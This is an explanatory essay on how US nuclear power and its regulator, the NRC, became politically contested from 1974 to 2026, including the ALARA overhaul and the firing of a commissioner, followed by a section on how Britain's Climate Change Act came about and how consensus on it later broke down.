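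The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC. It gave weapons and energy research to one new agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Holifield, still one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, sponsored the bill. According to Voteview, the House passed an early version 355–25 in December 1973, and the final vote the following October was 372–1 (*Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*).

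This is good evidence that both parties accepted an independent regulator, but members did not necessarily want a stricter one. The Arab oil embargo had just ended, and the act's stated purposes include developing all energy sources and making the nation self-sufficient in energy. A member could have voted for it hoping that a more trusted regulator would make reactors easier to build.

Congress also tried to protect the NRC from party control. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

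These rules prevent a president from filling the whole commission with members of one party, but they do less to prevent a change of direction. If the outgoing president's party holds three seats, a successor has to replace only one of those members to reverse the majority. The president can also make any commissioner chairman at any time. The cap applies to party membership, not opinions, so a president who wants looser rules can look for someone in the other party who agrees. The NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

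### The movement against nuclear power

Public worry about radiation began with nuclear weapons tests, which spread fallout over populated areas in the 1950s. The first large protests against power plants soon followed. In 1963 and 1964, residents helped stop one reactor planned for the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

Environmental groups were undecided at first, because reactors did not pollute the air as coal plants did. Walker and Wellock think a dispute over the heated cooling water that reactors released did much to turn these groups against nuclear power. The water could harm fish, and the AEC said it had legal authority only over radiation. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that the permitted radiation dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country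 received it. Most specialists rejected the estimate, because only someone standing at a plant's fence all year could receive that dose. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, which angered the industry without winning over many critics.

The Vietnam War had also made people less willing to believe officials. After a debate between a radiation expert from a government laboratory and a critic of the AEC, one student said of the expert, "we can't believe him. He works for the government." By the late 1970s the movement was holding mass demonstrations. The best known was at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, where police arrested more than 1,400 people.

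### How the party label arose

*Nuclear Cognition*, de Kirby and Nordhaus's review of 50 years of research on attitudes to nuclear power, gives the fullest account of how nuclear power became a party issue. They argue that politicians, scientists and activists divided first, along cultural lines, and the public followed. People who distrusted large corporations and the military associated reactors with both. Barry Commoner, a biologist and prominent opponent, asked a 1979 rally "Who owns the air?" and blamed utilities and oil companies for exposing people to radiation. People who valued economic growth and established authority tended to favor reactors.

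De Kirby and Nordhaus take the order of events from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In that account, opponents first publicized disagreements among experts about safety. Press coverage then increased and became more negative, Congress and the courts got involved, and public opinion changed last. Cues from presidents probably strengthened nuclear power's association with the Republican Party. Ronald Reagan raised spending on nuclear energy by nearly 40 percent while cutting solar power and conservation by two-thirds, so Republican voters could easily tell which kind of energy their party favored.

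De Kirby and Nordhaus want more reactors built, and they wrote the review to help supporters argue for them. Their emphasis on activists and politicians can make it seem that the public adopted its doubts from those groups. Walker and Wellock give more weight to the AEC's behavior, such as hiding the cooling tests. The two accounts are compatible, since the public mostly learned of such behavior from the AEC's critics, but they differ on whether better communication could have prevented the decline.

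Elite cues also explain the gap between the parties better than they explain the fall in overall support. By de Kirby and Nordhaus's account, 70 to 80 percent of Americans supported nuclear power before 1977 or 1978, but fewer than 40 percent did in some polls from the mid-to-late 1980s. Suppose the two parties were the same size and 75 percent of each began in favor. If Republican support had not changed, Democratic support would have had to fall to 5 percent to bring the total down to 40. It did not fall nearly that far, so many Republicans must have changed their minds too, despite Reagan's support for nuclear power.

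Energy prices explain the overall trend better. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a study in which Gupta and colleagues analyzed nearly half a century of polls. Worries about energy supply explained about as much of the variation in support for nuclear power as the three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) combined. Oil was expensive in the 1970s and cheap by 1986. When it was expensive again in 2010, Gallup found that a record 62 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy.

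It is hard to say exactly when the partisan gap opened. Gallup's current series begins only in 1994, and Republicans have usually favored nuclear power more than Democrats since then. Later polls show a moderate and stable gap. In 2018, 53 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats wanted more nuclear power, a gap of 14 points. Over the previous decade, support had risen and fallen together in both parties, even as the parties moved apart on climate change. The gap between women and men has been larger than the gap between the parties, at 19 points in the mid-1970s and 18 in 2018.

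Politicians did not always vote along party lines. In 1983 the Senate cut off money for a breeder reactor that Reagan wanted. Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, describes an alliance of conservatives who thought the reactor would never pay for itself and liberals who feared that its plutonium would help more countries build bombs.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose cooling water. Much of the core melted, but the containment building held. Little radiation escaped, and investigators found almost no effect on the health of people nearby.

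Resources for the Future, a Washington research organization, reviewed more than 40 polls taken over the next nine months. The pollster Louis Harris had asked for years whether people favored building more nuclear plants, and supporters had always outnumbered opponents:

| Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
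| January 1980 | 12 points |

The lead briefly disappeared that fall, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January it had recovered to almost half its earlier size. Opinions about safety changed even less. The share of people who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" was only two points higher just after the accident than in October 1978.

Opinion had already turned against local plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978, Harris found that people opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 percent, a sharp reversal from previous years. CBS News and the *New York Times* asked the same question shortly after the accident and got almost the same answers. In Gallup polls that asked a similar question, opposition to a local plant rose from 45 percent in 1976 to 60 percent in 1979 and 73 percent in 1986. Comparing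 polls by different companies is risky, but together these figures suggest that much of the rise between 1976 and 1979 came before the accident.

The results also depended heavily on wording. Across 12 questions that mentioned both new plants and safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how reassuring the question was. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt until safety issues were resolved, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to new licenses if the government required better standards. Most people apparently wanted stricter regulation rather than an end to nuclear power.

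### State bans and licensing delays

In June 1976, three years before the accident, California's legislature banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The law was milder than an initiative that voters were about to decide on, which would have severely restricted nuclear power. Voters then rejected the initiative by about two to one.

A utility challenged California's ban, arguing that federal law preempted it by leaving radiation safety to the NRC. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in 1983. It accepted California's argument that the ban's purpose was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down early. More than a dozen states eventually adopted bans or conditions, including Massachusetts and Oregon, but also Kentucky and West Virginia, where reactors would have competed with local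 coal.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing full-power operating licenses until August 1980. It also ordered changes to plants already under construction and required evacuation plans for everyone within about 10 miles. The evacuation rule gave local governments a way to block a finished reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that no plan could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The Republican county executive and the Democratic governor, Mario Cuomo, both took this position. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion but never operated commercially.

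### Yucca Mountain

Bans like California's would end once the country had somewhere to put its nuclear waste, so the search for a site affected the whole industry. In 1982 Congress passed a law with support from both parties that required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and begin accepting waste by 1998. By 1986 three finalists remained, in Texas, Washington State and Nevada. The next year Congress told the department to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain. The speaker of the House was from Texas and the majority leader was from Washington, while Nevada had only two House members.

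The dispute that followed divided politicians more by geography than by party. When George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's Republican governor vetoed it, as the law allowed. Congress overrode the veto by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate, with about half of House Democrats and 15 Democratic senators in favor. Both of Nevada's senators, one from each party, voted no.

The dispute over Yucca Mountain became more partisan as Nevada gained influence. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, became Senate majority leader in 2007. In the 2008 presidential campaign, John McCain supported the project and Barack Obama opposed it. Nevada was a swing state, and Obama won it. In 2010 his administration asked to withdraw the license application and dissolved the office running the project. The country had no other site in preparation, so California's ban on new nuclear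 plants remained in force.

### Did politics stop construction?

Supporters of nuclear power often say that protest and overregulation killed the industry after Three Mile Island. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and stopped the growth of the American fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

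Reactor construction was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Federal regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 but only two in 1979, according to Pope.

One reason was that growth in electricity demand slowed from more than 7 percent a year to about 4 percent in the 1970s. Over 10 years, demand almost doubles at 7 percent growth but rises by about 48 percent at 4 percent. A utility that had planned for the higher rate therefore needed only about half the new capacity it had expected.

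Interest rates also rose, which made delays much more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion when it starts building a plant and repays nothing until the plant opens. It would then owe:

| Interest rate | Opens after 6 years | Opens after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | $1.42 billion | $1.79 billion |
| 12 percent | $1.97 billion | $3.11 billion |

A four-year delay adds about $0.4 billion at the lower rate and $1.1 billion at the higher one, though the effect is smaller for real utilities because they borrow in stages. Because delays and high interest rates make each other more expensive, it is difficult to divide the blame between politics and economics. A lawsuit or new safety rule that a company could have afforded in 1968 might have ruined it in 1980, but high interest rates would also have done less damage to a plant that opened on time.

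Many delays had nothing to do with opponents. Manufacturers moved quickly from small reactors to very large ones, and construction often began before the engineers had finished the design. Large coal plants had some of the same problems. In the Pacific Northwest, a group of public utilities started five reactors to meet demand that never appeared. The group finished only one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

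Regulation raised costs too, though people disagree about how much of the expense was wasted. Pope says most studies found that safety and security largely justified the costs. *After Three Mile Island*, an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, argues that activists who learned to find faults in particular plants created whatever safety culture the industry had, and that a Republican Congress then weakened regulation in the 1990s. France, where a single state-owned utility built many reactors to standard designs, came to get more than 70 percent of its electricity from them. Its success suggests that nuclear power did not have to become so expensive, but France differed from the United States in industrial organization as well as in politics.

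The 2000s are a partial test of what happens when political support for nuclear power grows. In 2005 Congress approved, with votes from both parties, loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors, and utilities soon applied to build more than two dozen. Natural gas prices fell sharply in 2008 and 2009, and companies began shelving their plans even as public support for nuclear power reached its record high.

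## Nuclear power since 2010: agreement on reactors, dispute over the regulator

Both parties in Congress now want more nuclear reactors. In November 2026 the House voted 397–2 to simplify licensing for plants that recycle reactor fuel. But the parties increasingly disagree about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has checked reactor safety since Congress separated that job from promoting reactors. Since 2025 Donald Trump has fired one of its Democratic commissioners and ordered an overhaul of its rules.

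### Support rises in both parties

Support for nuclear power fell after reaching a record 62 percent in 2010. In 2016, when gas prices were low, a majority of Americans opposed using it, for the only time since Gallup first asked in 1994. By March 2025 support was back to 61 percent, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Democrats were still less supportive than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The table compares the March 2025 poll with Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

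| Poll | View | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | Favor using nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Pew, April–May 2025 | Favor more nuclear plants | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

The three polls asked different questions and grouped independents differently, so the fall in the partisan gap from 28 points to 10 is not a trend. A voter who is content with the country's 94 reactors but sees no need for more would favor nuclear energy in Gallup's 2025 poll and oppose new plants in Pew's. In Gallup's 2026 poll, the same voter could ask for the same emphasis as now, as 26 percent of adults did. Gallup also counted independents separately in 2025, whereas the other two sets of figures group independents who lean toward a party with that party's declared supporters.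 Leaners tend to hold milder views, so including them usually narrows the gap.

The 10-point gap was still the smallest for any of the six energy sources in Gallup's 2026 poll, and the next smallest, for coal, was 30 points. The gap on nuclear power had narrowed since 2021, because the share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on it rose by 10 points while Republicans' views changed less. But in a poll of about 1,000 adults, the sampling error on such a gap is six or seven points either way.

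Other poll questions do not show the same narrowing of the partisan gap. On Pew's question, support rose 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans from 2020 to 2025, so the gap hardly changed. On Gallup's older question, Republican support rose 12 points from 2023 to 2025 and Democratic support did not rise as much, so the gap widened. The rise in support is better established than the narrowing. In 2020 only 37 percent of Democrats told Pew they favored more nuclear plants, and five years later a small majority did.

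People are less keen on having a reactor nearby. In 2026, 53 percent opposed a plant in their own area and 45 percent favored one, a much narrower gap than Gallup found between 2001 and 2007. The parties were 19 points apart, less than the 29 points between women and men.

### What brought Democrats round

Climate change gave Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power, which many of them had opposed. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40 percent said that nuclear power was clean or low-carbon, twice the share who cited efficiency, the next most common answer. Pew did not report the reasons by party, but Democratic politicians make the same argument. In *Latta, Peters Applaud House Passage of Nuclear REFUEL Act*, from Bob Latta's office, Scott Peters, the California Democrat who co-sponsored the fuel recycling bill, called it a win for clean energy and the environment.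 Latta, the Republican co-sponsor, talked about rising demand for power and lower costs.

Rising electricity demand matters to Democrats too. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, cited data centers, manufacturing and electrification when arguing for more reliable, low-pollution power in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Castor, 2026). American electricity use had been almost flat for more than a decade before data centers helped push it up in the 2020s. Gallup noted in 2025 that Google, Amazon and other big technology companies had promised to back a major expansion of nuclear power. The nuclear industry is also interested in restarting closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

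New reactor designs may also have helped, since many are much smaller than existing reactors and their developers expect to build them faster. In March 2026, the NRC gave TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming. By July 4, test reactors from three start-ups had reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. House discusses new nuclear reactors, permitting reform bills* (2026). Few voters are likely to follow these projects. Their main effect was probably on politicians, who could support a new industry without defending the cost and delays of the old one.

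Merkley and Stecula's work on climate suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for reactors should have put Democratic voters off. He signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025, but Gallup found more Democratic support in March 2026 than in 2021. Gallup did not ask this question between those two polls, so some Democrats may have become less supportive after the orders without the polls showing it. But Democratic voters were also hearing from their own party's politicians that the country needed reactors, whereas Republican voters had seldom heard their politicians argue for climate policy.

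### The ADVANCE Act of 2024

The parties had already agreed on the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed up reactor approvals. It lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC and let the agency pay more to recruit specialists. It also required a new mission statement that commits the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. According to *Panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills* (Portuondo, 2026), industry advocates had seen the old licensing process as too cumbersome.

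The House passed the act 393–13 in May 2024, and the Senate passed it 88–2 in June. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, cast the two Senate votes against it. Joe Biden signed it on July 9. The act's sponsors had attached it to a bill renewing grants for fire departments, which few members wanted to oppose, so these totals may overstate support for the nuclear part. But in February the House had passed a similar standalone nuclear bill 365–36.

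The act left the NRC's structure and its basic duty to protect public safety unchanged, but it put large majorities of both parties on record as wanting the agency to work faster. The NRC now cites both the act and Trump's orders to explain its new rules (NRC, 2026), although those rules go much further than the act.

### Executive Order 14300 and a commissioner's dismissal

Executive Order 14300, signed by Trump on May 23, 2025, gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its regulations (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). It also required fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. To enforce them, it called for caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover from applicants (Power Magazine), so a long review would cost the NRC money.

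By September 2026 the overhaul covered 71 guidance documents and 47 regulations, which the agency was rewriting through 27 rulemakings. Some of the changes are routine, such as updated procedures for public records requests. Others affect safety more directly. One removes parts of the requirement to assess what an aircraft crash would do to a reactor. The NRC considers those parts duplicative.

Trump had separately ordered independent agencies to send their regulations to the White House for review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs now checks major NRC rules before the agency proposes them and again after the public has commented. These reviews can be slow. On September 1, 2026, a final rule on the use of credit ratings had been with the office for 358 days, according to a tracker kept by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

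In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said Trump had acted without the cause the law required. About a year later the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a different agency, that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies. The cap on commissioners from one party now offers little protection, because a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

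Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, responded by warning that Democratic support for nuclear legislation "will evaporate" if the administration fires or threatens another commissioner (*Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of Six Nuclear Energy Bills*, 2026). In the same speech, he praised nuclear plants as a source of carbon-free power and backed most of the bills under discussion.

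Democrats also worry that the NRC has too few staff left to do inspections. Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey said that more than 400 career staff had left the agency since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). His proposal to raise pay for the agency's senior managers had Republican support.

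### "As low as reasonably achievable"

For 50 years, nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limits. Those limits are 100 millirem a year for members of the public, about as much as ten chest X-rays, and 50 times that (5 rem) for workers. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping these limits but replacing ALARA with a graded approach, under which precautions become stricter as a worker's potential dose approaches the limit.

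ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. The agency kept the model but argues that ALARA is ambiguous and makes plants more cautious than necessary, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. These positions are compatible because a precaution can reduce a real risk and still cost far more than the reduction is worth.

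The word "reasonably" already allows plant operators to consider cost, but it doesn't specify how much they should spend. According to the physics organization AIP, the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. (A person-rem is one rem of dose to one person, or the same total spread over several people.) If new shielding would spare 20 workers 0.1 rem each, or two person-rem in total, it would be worth up to $10,400 at that rate. An operator could refuse to install it if it cost $50,000.

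In ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says that the agency is "just removing the ambiguity" and that exposure standards for workers and the public will not change. He expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements will help companies that design small reactors. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calls ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. The industry's trade association says that plants will keep trying to reduce doses anyway, and they have a financial reason to, since work is slower and more expensive where radiation is higher.

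Nieh's assurance holds for the main annual limits but not for everything in the proposal. The NRC also wants to raise the dose limits for the gases and liquids that plants release, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Plants could request higher public limits in some circumstances, and workers' doses could be averaged over several years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, warns that permissible doses could rise in some cases while staying below the overall cap.

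The change would also separate the United States from the many other countries that have adopted ALARA. American companies that want to sell reactors abroad would still have to satisfy regulators who apply it.

Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, has said that the White House was not pressuring the NRC to take a specific action on ALARA. The order partly supports this, since it instructed the agency to "reconsider" the standard and did not explicitly instruct it to drop ALARA. But a commissioner who wanted to keep ALARA would have known that Trump had fired Hanson. Nieh told a conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" from the country's needs (Acharya, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, 2026). That is a reasonable description of what the ADVANCE Act calls for, but it does not address the concern that commissioners may decide differently if they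 can lose their jobs over a decision.

### Independent reviews of new reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts. In 1956 it warned about a reactor near Detroit, and the government kept the warning from Michigan's governor. In 2026 Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill to focus the committee on new and safety-significant issues. "China is racing to build reactors while we bury our own designs in paperwork," she said in a statement (*Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2026).

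Castor agreed with narrowing the committee's work but objected to a clause in the original bill that let it review applications only when the NRC, the agency it advises, asked. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, gave two examples of problems the committee had found on its own initiative: a weakness in the cooling of a small reactor designed by NuScale, and corrosion in a test reactor planned by Kairos Power.

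Republicans removed the clause after negotiating with Democrats, and Pallone then supported the bill, as he explained in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup of Energy and Environment Bills* (2026). The Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved it and five other nuclear bills in September. The House passed all six in November, including a uranium enrichment bill by 394 votes to 3, according to *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026). As passed, the bill Pallone supported lets the safety committee decline reviews that do not merit its attention, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*.

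On November 12, before the Senate had acted, the NRC announced its own rule limiting the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. It used a direct final rule, which lets an agency skip the usual proposal stage unless it receives significant objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. Democrats, who had won a concession on the bill, had no comparable way to bargain over the NRC's rule.

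### Did the old rules block safe plants?

Republican leaders on the Energy and Commerce Committee say that burdensome rules and costly licensing have made it hard to expand nuclear power (Portuondo, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*, 2026). Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington State, gave the best evidence for this in the 2026 debate. She pointed out that the NRC must hold a hearing on a reactor application even when nobody has asked for one. She said these hearings had delayed three advanced reactors that faced no opposition, and three more were waiting. One of the six bills would end the requirement but keep hearings for people who request them.

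Such a delay adds cost without an obvious safety benefit, because NRC staff have already reviewed the design and the public has other chances to comment. Even a safe reactor may never be built if its developer runs out of money while waiting. Supporters of the overhaul can also argue that excessive caution about reactors harms people, because the coal and gas plants that run instead pollute the air.

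But design and construction caused more trouble than licensing at Vogtle in Georgia, the site of the only two reactors that American companies have both started and finished building this century. The NRC licensed both in February 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came from incomplete designs, faulty parts, inexperienced workers and the main contractor's bankruptcy. Faster licensing would have solved few of these problems. It might help small reactors more, because a fixed licensing cost is a larger share of a cheaper project, but few companies have built one.

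The evidence for ending uncontested hearings also has little bearing on whether to drop ALARA or let a president fire commissioners, so each change needs its own justification. The administration combined so many changes in one program with one deadline that it made it harder for Democrats to support the useful parts without appearing to accept the rest.

### Agreement on a technology and agreement on its regulator

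On September 18, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray wrote to Nieh to question the overhaul. Both are Democrats, and no Republican signed. In the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they ask the NRC to justify each change, disclose its staff's objections and say what would make it restore a rule. They also say they favor an "efficient, risk-informed" regulatory system that can support new reactors.

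Two signatures are weak evidence that each party as a whole has taken a side. Letters like this often come only from the party out of power, and these signers are the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that set the NRC's budget. The compromise over the safety committee also shows that Republicans will accept some limits on the overhaul. Pallone's threat is stronger evidence of a partisan dispute, because he made his party's votes for nuclear power depend on how a Republican president treats the NRC.

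Agreeing on a technology is easier than agreeing on its regulator. Peters can vote for a reactor bill to cut emissions and Harshbarger can vote for it to compete with China, without either accepting the other's reason. But a regulator makes decisions for years after the vote, so each party has to trust it even when the other appoints its leaders. The polls above cover only reactors, so they cannot show whether voters are also divided over the NRC.

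A similar dispute concerns which agency should do the checking. The three start-ups that reached criticality by July did so under a Department of Energy pilot program, in which the department itself authorizes the test reactors. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for these reactors the government has partly reunited promotion and regulation, which Congress separated in 1974. Castor won Republican support for a bill requiring the department to publish its authorization decisions within 24 hours. One of the start-ups, Aalo Atomics, wants Congress to make the program permanent and let companies use its test data when they apply to the NRC for a license.

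Distrust of the regulator could eventually reduce support for reactors as well. Pallone argues that the country will stop building them if the public loses confidence in their safety. The NRC's predecessor hid unfavorable safety tests, which helped critics discredit the whole industry. The new rules could also be reversed. A Democratic president could use the power confirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* to replace the members of Nieh's commission, and the new members could propose restoring ALARA. Companies designing reactors to run for 60 years would have to plan for both sets of rules.

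## Britain's Climate Change Act and Germany's nuclear exit

In October 2008 British members of Parliament (MPs) voted 463–3 for a law requiring deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513–79 to close the country's nuclear plants. Large parties of left and right supported both measures. By 2026 the British Conservatives had promised to repeal the climate law, and Germany's Christian Democrats, who had led the 2011 decision, were leading a government that called the exit a mistake. In each country a newer party on the right had won support partly by attacking what the older parties had agreed on.

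### How party rivalry produced the Climate Change Act

Until 2005 Britain's two largest parties mostly avoided the subject of climate change. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, describe a "passive consensus" in which neither party saw much to gain from measures that might raise people's bills. Tony Blair's Labour government was going to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2010.

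Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, came up with the idea for a climate law. Their draft bill required emissions to fall every year. According to Carter and Childs in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, the campaigners deliberately left open how the country should make the cuts, and did not rule out nuclear power, because they wanted to avoid a distracting argument. Unlike the American energy tax of 1993, the draft therefore gave opponents no particular tax or technology to dislike. Three MPs, one from each main party, introduced it in April 2005.

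That December the Conservatives, who had lost three elections in a row, chose David Cameron as leader. Cameron used the environment to soften the party's image, and in September 2006 he publicly called for the bill. The environment secretary, Labour's David Miliband, had been unenthusiastic, but he said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate. Cameron's support also helped Miliband persuade doubtful cabinet colleagues, since the Conservatives could no longer attack Labour for the bill. The passive consensus had become what Carter and Jacobs call a "competitive consensus," with each party trying to look greener than the others.

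Between mid-2007 and mid-2010, only 5 to 10 percent of voters named the environment as one of the main issues facing the country. But the campaign's organizers found that about 200 postcards from constituents would usually persuade an MP to sign a motion backing the bill, and 412 of the 646 MPs eventually signed.

Both of these accounts come partly from participants. Jacobs advised Gordon Brown, Blair's chancellor and successor, and Childs works for Friends of the Earth. They had reasons to overrate Labour ministers and the campaign, so they are more believable when they give a Conservative leader so much of the credit.

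The final vote made Conservative support look firmer than it was. About two-thirds of the party's MPs voted for the bill that October, but far fewer than a third had done so in June, when it won an earlier vote 344–3, as the Labour MP Challen (2008) complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill*. MPs miss votes for many reasons, but some of the absent Conservatives probably disliked the bill and did not want to oppose their leader openly.

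### How the Act was meant to bind later governments

No British Parliament can bind the next one, because any later majority can repeal an act. The designers of the Climate Change Act therefore tried to make any retreat from its goals slow and public. They began with a legal duty to cut emissions to at least 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050.

A distant target alone would let each government leave the work to its successors, so the Act also limits total emissions over five-year periods, called carbon budgets. Worthington's argument for budgets was that a country can reach a target for a single year by a "really wiggly path." Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to emit 80 in the fifth year from now:

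| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cuts | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 440 |
| Last-minute cut | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 480 |

Both paths meet the target, but the second adds 40 more units to the atmosphere. A five-year budget of 440 would rule it out.

Governments must set each budget about 12 years before it begins. Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, put the seventh before Parliament in June 2026 (Miliband, 2026). It allows emissions of 535 million metric tons from 2038 to 2042, about 87 percent below the 1990 level. Britain must hold at least two general elections before 2038. Companies get time to plan, and a new government inherits limits it did not choose. But ministers can also take credit for a strict budget knowing that somebody else will have to meet it.

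The third part of the design is the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts who recommend the level of each carbon budget and report on progress every year. Ministers may reject its advice on a budget but must publish their reasons. One official told Carter and Jacobs that ministers "felt they couldn't really do less" than the committee recommended. In 2011 the coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats accepted the committee's proposed budget despite misgivings at the Treasury.

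The Act could have been stricter. Cameron wanted the committee to set targets itself, which Labour refused. Friends of the Earth wanted binding annual targets, and its first draft would have cut ministers' pay for repeated failure. The final Act has no such penalty, but it requires the government to prepare policies for meeting its carbon budgets. Campaigners can sue if the government fails to do so. The High Court ruled Conservative governments' plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The court could make ministers produce a better plan but could not choose the policies in it.

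### How the consensus ended

Cross-party agreement first weakened in 2012 and 2013, when skeptical Conservative MPs and right-wing newspapers attacked climate policy and the coalition refused to set a new target for cleaner electricity. Conservative leaders still supported the Act. In June 2019 Theresa May, in her last weeks as prime minister, raised the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero, which requires the country to remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The House of Commons approved the change after about an hour and a half of debate, without a recorded vote.

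Net zero was a harder promise to keep than an 80 percent target, which leaves room for the emissions that are most difficult to cut. It affects home heating, cars, farming and flights, whereas much of Britain's earlier progress had come from replacing coal plants, which few households noticed. Then gas prices soared around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Jim Watson of University College London told Carbon Brief that gas was the main cause of high energy bills, but climate policies also added to them, and critics could point to both on the same bill.

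Reform UK, a populist party to the right of the Conservatives, promised to "ditch net-zero." It won 14 percent of the vote in 2024 and was leading national polls by October 2025. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, dropped the 2050 net-zero target in March 2025 and promised on October 2 to repeal the Climate Change Act. Theresa May called this a "catastrophic mistake" that "upends 17 years of consensus," as Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash* reports.

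The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that make people poorer. It promises a strategy for cheap energy instead, and says the party is not giving up on climate change. Carbon Brief correctly replies that the Act does not prescribe any policy, but ministers must still find policies that keep emissions under a fixed total, even if they would rather go more slowly. Badenoch's description of the Act as "Labour's law" is harder to defend, since Labour agreed to it under pressure from a Conservative leader.

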